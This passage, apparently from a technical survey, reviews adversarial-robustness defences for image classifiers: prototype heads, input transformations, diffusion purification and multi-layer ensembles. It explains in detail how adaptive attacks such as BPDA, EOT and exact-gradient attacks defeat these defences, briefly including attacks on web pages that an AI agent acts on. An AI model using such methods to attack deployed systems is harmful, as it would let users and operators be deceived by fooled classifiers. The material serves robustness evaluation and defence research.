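| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Cross-entropy | 45.29% | 0.96% | – |

Classifying by distance is evidently not enough for robustness, since the cross-entropy model failed almost completely. The formula for *D* suggests one reason. Cross-entropy rewards a large difference between squared distances, and training can increase that difference by moving the prototypes far apart. With prototypes 1,000 apart, a difference of 10 between the squared distances puts the boundary only 0.005 from the image.

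The guarantee also supports a refusal rule, under which the classifier answers only when the half-difference exceeds the attacker's budget ε. The classifier then assigns the same label to every image within ε of an accepted input, including the original image that the attacker started from. If it labels the original correctly, the attacker can cause a refusal but not an accepted wrong answer. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the rule refused about 20% of the clean test images.

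Voráček and Hein computed the exact smallest change that fools an l2 prototype classifier with several prototypes per class, keeping pixel values within their permitted range. The calculation takes about half a second per MNIST image. For their own classifier, the half-difference rule guaranteed robustness to changes of 0.39 on average, while the smallest change that fooled it averaged 1.99. For an MNIST model from Saralajew and colleagues, the half-difference rule gave a proven accuracy of 34.4% at an l2 budget of 1.58. The exact calculation raised this to 67.1% for the same model.

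Voráček and Hein trained on a tighter bound than the half-difference and reached 73.0% at the same budget, with 97.3% clean accuracy. The best neural network with a deterministic guarantee in their comparison had a proven accuracy of 62.8%. But under an l∞ budget of 0.3, their prototype classifier had a proven accuracy of 78.68%, well below the best network's 93.1%. A classifier that stored every training image as a prototype reached only 47.3% at the l2 budget of 1.58, so learning the prototypes helps.

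These exact results also suggest that an attack can greatly overestimate the change needed to fool a classifier. When Sitawarin and Wagner attacked a nearest-neighbour classifier that works directly on MNIST pixels, their successful changes had an average l2 norm of 6.6. Voráček and Hein found that l2 changes of at most 2 reduced the robust accuracy of a single-neighbour classifier to 23.7%. Sitawarin and Wagner's classifier used more neighbours, which may explain part of the difference, but their attack probably also missed many smaller changes.

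CIFAR-10 is much harder, because pixel distances are a poor guide to what a picture shows. Voráček and Hein moved their prototypes into the feature space of AlexNet, an older image network, with the features scaled so that distances between them match people's judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do. Clean accuracy rose to 80.3%, and 40.5% of the test images were provably robust within a set distance in that space. An earlier ResNet-50, adversarially trained for the same kind of distance, had only 9.8% accuracy under attack.

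The guarantee did not extend to pixel changes. Under l∞ attacks, the classifier's accuracy was 49% at a budget of 1/255, 23% at 2/255, 2% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255. Pixel changes that a person would hardly notice evidently moved AlexNet's features too far for the prototypes to classify them correctly. A prototype head needs an extractor that keeps such movements small, through either adversarial training or a limit on its Lipschitz constant, as in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026).

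## Changing the input layer

Pixel changes defeated Voráček and Hein's prototypes because AlexNet amplified the changes before the prototype comparison. A designer can try to stop such changes earlier by placing a function *q* in front of the network, so that the network classifies *q*(*x*) instead of *x*. The function may round the pixel values, compress the picture, resize it at random, filter it or redraw it.

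With an input layer *q* in front of the network, an attacker needs a picture *x* + δ within the budget for which the network gets *q*(*x* + δ) wrong. If *q* maps every picture within the budget to the same output as *x*, no such picture exists. If the outputs still differ enough to change the label, adversarial examples remain, and *q* can only make them harder to find, for example because its derivative is zero or its output varies between runs. Many input layers remove some adversarial examples and make others harder to find.

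### Coarser pixel values

The simplest input transformation *q* is a threshold that turns every pixel value below 128 into 0 and every other value into 255. Its derivative is zero except at the jump, so FGSM and PGD get no useful gradient for any image. BPDA restores a usable gradient, and any remaining protection depends on the image's pixel values.

A pixel of 200 has to fall by 73, to 127, before its thresholded value changes, while a pixel of 130 has to fall by only 3. Under the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the attacker can push only values from 120 to 135 across the threshold. Even under a budget of 0.3 (about 76 steps), which is common for MNIST, values below 52 and above 203 are out of reach. An MNIST digit is mostly nearly black background and nearly white strokes, so the attacker can flip little more than the grey pixels at the edges of the strokes. Thresholding also reduces accuracy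 only slightly, because a digit in pure black and white is still easy to read.

Photographs have pixel values all over the range, and a pixel that crosses the threshold jumps by the full 255. Suppose all 256 values are equally common and the attacker wants to raise a pixel by up to 8 steps. The table compares the threshold to no rounding and to bit-depth reduction, which keeps fewer bits per value (three bits leave eight levels).

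| Levels | Values the attacker can raise | Size of the rise | Average rise over all values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (no rounding) | 255 of 256 | up to 8 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 56 of 256 | 36.4 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 8 of 256 | 255 | 8.0 |

Rounding pixel values to coarser levels leaves the attacker fewer pixels to change but makes each change larger. If a classifier scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixels, these effects cancel on average for a photograph with evenly spread pixel values, so rounding does not improve robustness. On MNIST, the attack raises the score by close to zero on average, because few pixels have values near the rounding threshold.

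Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, bypassed bit-depth reduction with BPDA. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and found that seven, most of which change the input, relied on unusable gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

In 2017, Xu, Evans and Qi used coarser input values to detect attacks. Their method, feature squeezing, compares the network's output for a picture with its output for a simplified version, and rejects the picture if the two differ too much. An attacker who knows about the defense can add that difference to the loss and search for a picture that gets the same wrong label in both versions. Rounding doesn't prevent this on photographs, since the attacker can still change many of the rounded values.

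### Thermometer encoding

Buckman and colleagues (2018) replaced each pixel value with a row of bits, like the marks on a thermometer. With ten levels, bit *k* is 1 if the value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is greater than *k*/10. A value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising it to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, but raising it to 0.71 switches on one more bit. They aimed to break the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples.

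The encoding stops the network from responding in proportion to small pixel changes. But the first layer takes a weighted sum of the bits, so its response to each pixel is a step function, and ordinary training does not limit the height of the steps. If the step at 0.7 is high, moving a pixel from 0.69 to 0.71 has a larger effect than it would without the encoding.

Since gradient descent cannot work directly on bits, Buckman and colleagues designed an attack called LS-PGA for the codes. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the encoded network kept 50% accuracy against it, and 80% after adversarial training with seven steps of the same attack. Adversarial examples made for a different, adversarially trained network lowered the 80% to 67%, which should have raised doubts because a transfer attack should be weaker than a direct one.

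To attack thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues kept the bits in the forward pass and replaced each jump with a ramp, min(max(*x* − *k*/10, 0), 1), when computing the gradient. Without adversarial training, the network's accuracy fell to 1% at half the perturbation budget and to 0% at the full budget. The adversarially trained version fell from 80% to 30%, well below the 47% they measured for Madry and colleagues' network, which has no encoding. They attribute this gap to training against the weak LS-PGA attack, so the encoding made adversarial training less effective by making its training examples too easy.

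### Compression, smoothing and quilting

JPEG compression also rounds, but it rounds patterns instead of pixels. It cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, writes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from uniform brightness to fine checkerboards, and rounds the strength of each pattern, using the largest steps for the fine patterns. In most photographs these are weak and round to zero, so a small change made of fine patterns disappears, much as a small change to a white MNIST pixel does under a threshold. A change in the coarse patterns mostly survives.

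*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) compared JPEG compression (at quality 75 out of 100) and reducing pixel values to 3 bits with three other transformations on ImageNet. One of those three, cropping and rescaling, averages the network's predictions over 30 random crops.

Total variation minimisation discards a random half of the pixels and reconstructs the simplest picture that roughly matches the rest. The simplest picture is the one with the lowest total variation, which is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. If an attacker changes a row of three pixels from 100, 100, 100 to 100, 108, 100, its total variation rises from 0 to 16, and lowering the middle pixel by 8 brings it back to zero. An edge such as 100, 100, 200 is kept, because flattening it would change the picture too much. If the attacker raises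 the whole row by 8, the total variation stays the same, so the method doesn't remove the change.

Image quilting rebuilds the picture from patches of 5 by 5 pixels. It fills each place with a similar patch from a database of a million patches from clean images, so the finished picture contains no pixel that the attacker altered. However, the altered pixels still determine which patches the method picks, so the attacker can choose among clean patches. Guo and colleagues had expected quilting to remove the perturbation.

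In these tests, the attacker had the network's weights but did not know about the transformation. The table gives accuracy for changes averaging 6% of the image's l2 norm. The networks used with the three transformations were trained on transformed images. The comparison network was trained with ensemble adversarial training, which uses FGSM examples generated against the network itself and another network.

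| Defence | No attack | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 65.41% | 49.52% | 43.89% | 44.92% | 41.06% |
| Total variation | 66.29% | 31.37% | 40.99% | 44.69% | 48.41% |
| Quilting | 69.66% | 39.55% | 33.22% | 34.54% | 30.51% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 80.3% | 69.15% | 5.07% | 1.84% | 22.23% |

The comparison favours the transformations, because the attacks on the adversarially trained network used the whole defence, while the attacks on the other three left out the transformation. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression were weak even under this lenient test. Guo and colleagues concluded that a good transformation should be random and have no usable derivative, and they left attacks designed for their defences to future work.

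Athalye and colleagues supplied those attacks, using BPDA for JPEG compression, EOT for random cropping, and both for total variation minimisation and quilting. Changes of only 1% of the picture's length reduced the strongest defence's accuracy to 0%, compared with over 60% in the original tests at that size. The attack also produced the chosen wrong class every time. The transformations had evidently hidden the gradient without removing the adversarial examples.

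Any transformation applied to every input also distorts the clean ones. Guo and colleagues' ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76% without a transformation, and the three transformations in the table lowered it by 6 to 11 points. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) avoid this loss by altering only inputs that a separate detector has flagged. They attack the flagged picture again until its label changes, on the theory that an adversarial example lies just across the boundary from its original class. They acknowledge that this is harder for examples far from the boundary. An informed attacker with spare budget could therefore push the picture further into the wrong class, or evade the detector.

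### Random resizing and padding

Xie and colleagues (2018) added a random step before an ImageNet network. The step enlarges each 299 by 299 pixel image to a random size of up to 330 by 330 and places it at a random position on a black 331 by 331 square, giving about 12,500 combinations of size and position. Their strongest attack optimised a single change to each image over a small fixed set of these combinations. It reduced the network's accuracy to 32.8% on images it had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack on a much larger set as computationally impossible.

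The attacker doesn't need to try every combination, because EOT works with a few new draws at each step. The earlier attack had fitted its change to a fixed set of combinations. Athalye and colleagues used EOT with a budget of 8/255 and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, counting an attack as successful only if the network made an error in all ten runs.

The failure of random resizing and shifting makes sense because both preserve nearly everything in the picture, including the attacker's change. Networks also learn to recognise a cat at many positions and sizes, so a change that makes the network mistake a cat for a dog at one size tends to work at others. A random transformation protects the network only insofar as changes that fool it under one random draw fail under most others.

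*Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes a defence that combines many individually weak transformations, including coarser colours, JPEG noise, swirls, zooms and contrast changes. The combination makes the gradients noisier and the attack slower. But Athalye and colleagues, citing earlier work on combined defences, say that a combination is usually not much stronger than its strongest part.

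### Filters modelled on the visual cortex

The first layer of most image networks is a set of learned filters, each of which computes a weighted sum over a small patch of the image. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) replaced this layer with fixed filters in networks they call VOneNets. The filters are striped patches of different widths and orientations, matched to cells measured in the primary visual cortex of primates. The layer then applies simple nonlinear functions and adds random noise that grows with the response, as the noise in real neurons does. The rest of the network is trained as usual. Dapello and colleagues reported that VOneNets resisted white-box attacks better than the same networks with a learned first layer.

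Fixed filters, unlike rounding, have useful derivatives, so an attacker can use ordinary PGD and needs EOT only for the noise. Any lasting benefit must come from limiting how much the layer amplifies a change in its input. If a filter has 25 weights of size 0.04 and every pixel in the patch changes by at most ε, the filter's output changes by at most 25 × 0.04 × ε = ε. The output of a learned filter with 25 weights of size 0.2 could change by 5ε. Fixing the filters thus limits the first layer's share of the Lipschitz constant, but the second layer can still learn to multiply its inputs by five.

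The noise makes it harder for later layers to amplify the filters' outputs, because they would amplify the noise too, and training penalises the unstable answers that result. This is real protection, related to randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. The noise also misleads an attacker who averages over too few draws of it, so an evaluator should increase the number of draws until accuracy stops falling.

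In Siddiqui and Breuel's retraining experiments, robustness depended on several early layers, not just the first. This suggests that a stable first layer helps but is not enough by itself.

### Cleaning the picture with a generative model

A generative model learns what ordinary pictures look like. Several defences use one to replace the input with a similar but more typical picture, which an unmodified network then classifies. This replacement step is called purification. These defences are based on the assumption that adversarial examples lie off the manifold of natural images, the thin region of pixel space that real pictures occupy, and that moving the input back onto the manifold removes the attack.

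PixelDefend, by Song, Kim and colleagues (2018), uses a model that estimates how probable each pixel value is given the pixels before it. It goes through the picture and changes each value, within a limit, to the most probable one. Song and colleagues reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and thought an attack on the whole system was impractical because its gradient would vanish over so many steps. Athalye and colleagues avoided this problem with BPDA, which computes the gradient as if the cleaned picture were roughly equal to the input, and reduced accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make the network more robust.

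Defense-GAN (Samangouei et al., 2018) uses a generator *G* that turns a short list of random numbers *z* into a picture of a digit. To classify an image *x*, it searches for the *z* that makes *G*(*z*) most similar to *x*, then passes *G*(*z*) to the network. In the original tests, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded against the strongest version of the defense less than 5% of the time, even with no limit on how much it could change the image. An attack that works properly should always succeed without such a limit, so the low rate suggests that this one did not.

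Athalye and colleagues searched over *z* directly and found digits that the generator could produce, that resembled the original, and that still fooled the network. These digits differed from the originals by 46% more, on average, than those needed to fool the unprotected network. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return them unaltered, so the assumption about the manifold is false even on MNIST. The actual defence searches for *z* imperfectly and changes such pictures slightly, which was enough to stop this attack. A BPDA attack then lowered its accuracy to 55%. Part of Defense-GAN's remaining robustness therefore comes from the inaccuracy of its search.

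### Diffusion purification

Diffusion models brought much better generators. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, calls DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, the canonical diffusion defence for images. DiffPure first mixes the picture with random noise *n*,

*x*′ = √α · *x* + √(1 − α) · *n*

where α lies between 0 and 1, and then has a diffusion model remove the noise in many small steps. The noise is supposed to drown the attacker's change, and the model should fill in natural detail in its place.

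Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to run from −1 to 1, so a change of 8/255 becomes about 0.063. With α = 0.9, mixing in the noise shrinks the change to 0.06, while the noise in each value has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times as large. But if the attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by this amount, the whole change has a length of 3.3, about ten times the standard deviation of the noise along that direction, which is still 0.32. The noisy picture therefore still carries a clear trace of the attack, and whether that trace reaches the classifier depends on the denoising network.

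With α = 0.1, the factor falls to about 1.2, but the cat is almost as hard to make out as the attack. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) describes this as a tension between robustness and fidelity: too little noise preserves the attack, while too much may erase what identifies the class.

### Getting the gradient through the purifier

Purification may take dozens of passes through a large network, and storing all the intermediate values needed for an exact gradient takes a lot of memory. Most designers of such defences therefore treated BPDA as the strongest white-box attack, according to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023). BPDA relies on the purifier returning something close to the clean picture, as *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes. A diffusion model redraws many details at random, so the approximation is poor. In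 Wesego and Rooshenas's tables for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure has 81.40% robust accuracy under BPDA with EOT but 51.25% under PGD with EOT.

Nie and colleagues had gone beyond BPDA by using the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation and needs little memory. But *NADD* (2026) points out that the method's errors can make a defence look better than it is. Gradient checkpointing gives the exact gradient in principle. The attacker stores only the image after each denoising step, then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time. *ADBM* (2024) combines this with PGD and many random draws, and reports 41% to 46% robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy above 90%.

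*Keep It Real* (2025) shows that an attack's success depends heavily on the quality of its gradients. At a budget of 8/255, an attack that used a U-Net, a type of image-to-image network, left a diffusion-purified classifier with 69% accuracy, so the U-Net's gradients were of little use. When the attack computed the gradient through the entire defence, accuracy fell to 28.1% on average, with a worst-case estimate of 14.1%. The attack took two days on two A100 graphics processors, which is unlikely to stop a determined attacker.

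Other researchers designed attacks specifically for purifiers. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness, and adds a loss that makes the intermediate images deviate from their normal path. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging gradients over all random draws is also a problem, because if different draws are vulnerable to different changes, the average may not help fool any of them. Their attack therefore concentrates on the draws that are easiest to fool.

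Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue instead in *DiffBreak* that standard attacks work better than these special ones once the gradients are right. They found errors in all the earlier checkpointing code they examined. For example, rounding made some programs run the denoiser at slightly different time steps in the forward and backward passes. Many evaluations also averaged too few draws, whereas Kassis and colleagues used up to 128 on CIFAR-10.

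They also offer a theorem that an attack through the purifier changes the denoiser's weights so that it generates adversarial pictures. The weights do not actually change, but the theorem treats the denoiser's behaviour on an altered picture as that of a network with different weights. In plainer terms, an attacker can mislead the denoiser like any other neural network. This is a sound objection to the idea that purification always returns natural pictures, but it does not establish how large a change the attacker needs.

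### Several tries at a random defence

With a random purifier, a classifier may label the same adversarial example correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose an example fools the classifier in one run out of five. A test with a single run would count it as a failed attack 80% of the time. If the attacker can submit it ten times, the chance that the classifier is right every time is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. DiffHammer and DiffBreak therefore count an attack as successful if the classifier is wrong in any of several runs, typically ten. Kassis and colleagues report that, by this measure, the robust accuracy of diffusion purification drops below 17.19%.

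Whether this is the right measure depends on the application. A spammer can resend a message, but an attacker gets only one try at a system that classifies a picture once. The measure also counts errors that the random noise would have caused without any attack. An adversarially trained network normally gives the same answer each time, so repeated submission does not lower its accuracy.

The natural remedy is to purify several copies and take a majority vote. If an example fools each run independently with a probability of one in five, a majority of eleven runs will be wrong only about 1% of the time. Kassis and colleagues found that voting helped partially against norm-bounded attacks. They then reduced accuracy under voting to about 0% with changes spread smoothly over many neighbouring pixels. Such changes resemble the coarse patterns that survive JPEG compression, and the denoiser is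 unlikely to treat them as noise. But this attack limits the change by how visible it is instead of by a fixed norm, so the result is not comparable with figures at 8/255.

### The latest purifiers beside adversarial training

Wesego and Rooshenas respond with a purifier called TARO, which adjusts the picture repeatedly instead of denoising it once. At each step, it asks the diffusion model for two or more estimates of the clean picture, made with different amounts of noise. In the two-estimate version, the coarse estimate *u*_c comes from a very noisy copy, and the fine estimate *u*_f comes from a less noisy one. The picture then moves towards

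*u*_c + γ(*u*_f − *u*_c)

with γ around 1.5. If the estimates for a pixel are 0.40 and 0.50, the target is 0.55, so the method exaggerates the detail that the fine estimate adds. A second version also uses a model of what adversarial changes look like, trained on examples from known attacks.

The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The results for TARO are the designers' own.

| Defence | Attack | Clean | Robust |
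|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | PGD with EOT | 91.41% | 51.25% |
| TARO, two estimates | PGD with EOT, approximate gradient | 93.41% | 88.27% |
| TARO, two estimates | AutoAttack with EOT, through all steps | 90.62% | 71.09% |
| TARO with a model of adversarial changes | AutoAttack with EOT, through all steps | 91.01% | 87.50% |
| Adversarial training (Gowal and colleagues, 2021) | As listed in *TARO* | 87.51% | 66.01% |
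| Adversarial training (Bartoldson and colleagues) | AutoAttack | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Wesego and Rooshenas compare TARO's 88.27% with adversarially trained networks that reach at most 66.01%. But the basic version of TARO has no advantage over Bartoldson and colleagues' network once the attack follows the gradient through all the purification steps. That test used only 128 pictures, so the 71.09% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. TARO's classifier needs no adversarial training, but every prediction requires many runs of a diffusion model.

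The 88.27% seems too high, given that the basic version's accuracy was only 69.21% under an l2 budget of 0.5. Every other purifier that Wesego and Rooshenas tested under both budgets was more accurate under the l2 budget. That is the expected pattern, because a change of that length spread evenly moves each value by only about 2.3/255. They suggest that smoother l2 changes are harder for TARO to correct. If so, many of these changes should also fool the classifier within the 8/255 budget, perhaps after trimming the few largest values, which would mean that the l∞ attack failed to find them.

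The 87.50% for the second version is more impressive, and the evaluation in the TARO paper was more careful than most. It attacked the whole system, averaged over random draws and checked that one deliberately blocked gradient inside the method made little difference. It also included the smooth attack from DiffBreak, run on 64 pictures at a time, which reduced DiffPure to 0.0% but left this version at 90.10%, close to its clean accuracy. When an attack has almost no effect, the defence may be very good or the attack may have lost its gradient. The model of adversarial changes also learned from particular attacks, so an informed attacker would try changes unlike those. Until other researchers attack this version, 87.50% is best treated as an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

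Comparisons with adversarial training need the same caution. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion defences, and uses PGD with 200 steps and 20 random draws as its stronger test. But it uses AutoAttack to compare the purifier with adversarial training, for uniformity. This favours the purifier, because AutoAttack works much better on an ordinary network than on a randomised one with many steps.

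The same difficulty appears in newer applications. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests diffusion purifiers on web-shop pages that an AI agent must act on, using an attack that differentiates through every denoising step. Running the attack for longer lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points and another's by 2.5. At a budget of 128/255, which is enough to turn a whole page uniformly grey, the two purifiers were still 35% and 30% accurate on ten pages. Unless guessing would do equally well, the attack still failed to find some adversarial examples. For text, the 2026 survey found no published adaptive attack on the two main diffusion purifiers, DiffuseDef and MaskPure, so their robustness to an informed attacker is unknown.

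## Changing the input and output layers together

Most input layers, including diffusion purifiers, feed a network with an ordinary output layer. A designer can also change both layers, so that an attack that gets through the input layer must also fool an unusual output layer. Researchers have paired thresholded input images with pictures as outputs, several input resolutions with a vote among layers, and random input noise with a vote among runs, which is the only one of these designs with a proof of robustness.

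### Networks that answer with a picture

Paranjape, Dubey and Gopalan (2020), in *Exploring the role of Input and Output Layers*, changed the input layer, the output layer, or both in small MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers. Their input layer turns every pixel black or white, so a small change to most MNIST pixels has no effect. Their output layer returns a 784-pixel image, the size of an MNIST digit, instead of ten scores. The first training image of each digit represents its class, and the network learns to turn every 5, for example, into the representative 5. The representatives serve as codewords, and the classifier picks the digit whose representative is nearest to the output in l2 distance.

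They ran attacks from a public library on images that the network classified correctly, then fed each resulting image back to the network. "Resistance" is the share of images on which the attack failed, either because it found nothing or because the network still correctly classified the image it found. The Boundary Attack is slow, so they ran it on only 500 random images. The last two rows of the table use other input transformations for comparison.

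| Network | Single pixel | Boundary Attack | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded input, ten scores | 0.98 | 0.933 | 0.606 | 0.994 |
| Ordinary input, picture as output | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.886 | 0.912 |
| Thresholded input, picture as output | 0.966 | 1.0 | 0.38 | 0.994 |
| Reduced colour depth | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Total variation minimisation | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

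A working Boundary Attack always returns a misclassified image, because it starts from one and never crosses to the correct side of the boundary. A resistance of 1.0 to the attack therefore does not by itself show perfect robustness. To attack a picture of a 5, it can start from a picture of a 3, because any answer other than "5" counts as an error. Against a very robust network, it stops far from the original, perhaps at something that still looks like a 3. The distance between the returned image and the original is therefore a more useful measure, but Paranjape and colleagues do not tabulate any distances.

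The reported failures need another explanation. The software may have found no misclassified image to start from, but such an image exists for every digit, so this would be a fault in the software. The rule for counting failures is a more likely cause. The attack ends just across the decision boundary, so any later disturbance can push the image back. If the attack searched among grey images and the network thresholded only the final result, the thresholding would erase most small changes. An attacker who knew about the threshold would include it in the search. Thresholding can't explain the 0.93 for the network without a threshold, but rounding the pixel values might.

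Gaussian noise fooled the network with both changes on 62% of the images, more than with either change alone. Paranjape and colleagues discount this result because the images look noisy to a person too. This is reasonable, since noise with a standard deviation of 50 steps out of 255 pushes a black pixel over the threshold only about 0.5% of the time, or about four pixels if the whole image is black, so changing the answer probably takes much stronger noise. But visible changes should then be discounted in the other columns too, which is impossible without perturbation sizes.

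The table also lacks a network with ordinary inputs and ordinary scores, so it doesn't show how much either change adds. The two comparison rows are a poor substitute because their results are hard to believe. Changing one pixel fooled these networks on 85% to 90% of the images. Such a change has an l2 length of at most 1, while the Carlini-Wagner attack, which can change every pixel, needed an average length of 1.36 to push an ordinary MNIST network into the easiest wrong class. Either the comparison networks were unusually fragile or something in the test inflated the attack's success.

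Paranjape and colleagues ran no gradient attacks, and they concede that thresholding does not rule out such attacks. An attacker could minimise the squared distance between the output picture and the representative of a wrong digit, as Tramèr and colleagues did with fixed class centres, and use BPDA to approximate the gradient through the threshold.

The picture output's 784 values also add less than one might expect. If the last layer is a plain weighted sum, picking the nearest representative is a linear rule, as with Wang's distance head, so an ordinary head with ten scores could make the same decisions. Paranjape and colleagues argue that a small disturbance matters less when spread over many output values, but all 784 values come from the same hidden features and can go wrong together.

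The method also failed on harder images. A version built on a ResNet did not reach 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. Paranjape and colleagues attribute this to the variety of images within each class. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Verma and Swami's single network also learned fixed codewords and reached 86.6%. The training procedure may be at fault, or the representative photographs may be too similar to each other in pixel distance.

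### Several resolutions and a vote among layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, made a far stronger claim, that their network's robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rivalled that of the best adversarially trained networks. Their input layer shrinks each picture to 16 by 16, 8 by 8 and 4 by 4 pixels, enlarges the copies again and stacks them with the original, so the network receives 12 colour channels instead of 3. It also adds random noise to each version, slightly changes its contrast and colour, and shifts it by up to three pixels to imitate the small, constant movements of the eye. They then fine-tuned a ResNet-152, already trained on ImageNet, on these stacks.

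At the output, they added linear heads to the intermediate layers and combined the predictions, because an attack on one layer seemed to leave most of the others unaffected. Attacking one layer's head at a budget of 8/255 reduced its accuracy to zero, but distant layers still mostly gave the right answer. An attack that made the final layer classify a dog as a car left dog-like features in the middle of the network. However, each attack targeted only one layer, so these results do not show how hard it is to fool many layers at once.

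Averaging the layers' logits would let large errors in one layer override the other layers' predictions. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore combine the logits with a three-step method called CrossMax.

1. From each predictor's logits, subtract that predictor's largest logit, so that its favourite class scores 0.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any predictor gives that class.
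3. For each class, take the median over the predictors, or the third-highest score when the predictors are layers of one network.

Suppose an attacker has fooled the third of three predictors.

| Predictor | Cat logit | Dog logit | Cat after step 1 | Dog after step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| 3 | 1 | 20 | −19 | 0 |

The average logits are 4 for "cat" and 8 for "dog", so averaging wrongly gives "dog". After step 1, the highest score for each class is 0, so step 2 changes nothing. The medians are 0 for "cat" and −3 for "dog", so CrossMax outputs "cat".

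The same arithmetic shows how CrossMax can mislead a gradient attack. Suppose the third predictor's logits are 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog" before the attack. The three dog scores are −4, −3 and −2 after step 1, and −2, −1 and 0 after step 2, so the combined dog score, their median, is −1. Raising the third predictor's dog logit to 3.5 moves that predictor towards "dog" but lowers the median to −1.5, so an attacker following the gradient of the combined score would undo the change. As long as most predictors rank "cat" first, the combined cat score is exactly 0 and provides no gradient.

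When more than half of the predictors rank the same class first, the median rule picks that class with or without step 2. In a test on ten separately trained networks at a budget of 4/255, accuracy under attack was 4% without step 2 and 22% with it. Step 2 could change the answer only where no class had a majority, so part of the gain may come from the misdirected gradient. An evaluator could check this by attacking the version without step 2 and testing the resulting images on the full version. Fort and Lakshminarayanan concluded from similar comparisons that CrossMax very likely does not mask gradients.

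Their best version without adversarial training combined three such networks. They reported robust accuracies of 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100 under the variant of AutoAttack for randomised defences, at 8/255. Clean accuracies were 90.20% and 67.71%. The best leaderboard entries at the time had robust accuracies of 73.71% and 42.67%. Light adversarial training raised their robust accuracies to 78.13% and 51.28%.

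The CIFAR-10 test used only 128 images, so its accuracy figure has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The headline figures also appear to measure accuracy when the attacked images pass through the random network again. In the same table, accuracy after both stages of the attack was 68.75% on CIFAR-10 and 37.32% on CIFAR-100. By that measure, the method already scored below the best CIFAR-100 entry.

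### The attack, the error and the corrected result

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, attacked a public demonstration version of the defence and at first reported robust accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that their attack had exceeded the budget, which limited changes to within 8/255 of the original image. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round could add another 8/255 to the result of the previous one. The changes reached about 31/255 after four rounds and could in principle reach 160/255, which is plainly visible. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake.

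In their corrected version of February 2025, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues still reduced robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Fort's own attack, which stayed within the budget, left robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. That figure, which he calls preliminary, is for a stronger version that uses all 54 layers of the ResNet-152. He describes the remaining robustness as non-trivial, which is fair for a network without adversarial training. But both sides now agree that a suitable attack removes much of the claimed robustness, and no published result shows the defence matching the best adversarially trained networks under such an attack.

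Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count, because they mislead people too. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images with a short list of labels. Most people took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain, as the network had. If this is common, robust accuracy at 8/255 understates how well the network agrees with human vision. The evidence is weak, though, because he used only two images and a short list of labels, and CIFAR pictures are hard to recognise even before an attack. A better test would show people a random sample of successful attacks on this network and on an adversarially trained one.

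Combining predictors has also given disappointing results in newer systems. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested language models that receive images through several vision encoders, and found that the least robust encoder limited the whole system's robustness. These systems do not use CrossMax, which is meant to prevent this, but the result suggests that adding a fragile predictor can reduce robustness.

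### Noise at the input and a vote at the output

A simpler combination is to add random noise and then take a vote. An early example, *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017), adds noise inside the network as well as at the input and combines the predictions of many runs. On CIFAR-10, combining 50 runs was about eight points more accurate than using a single run under weak attacks, but less accurate under strong ones. If most runs are wrong, the vote is almost always wrong, whereas a single run is still occasionally right.

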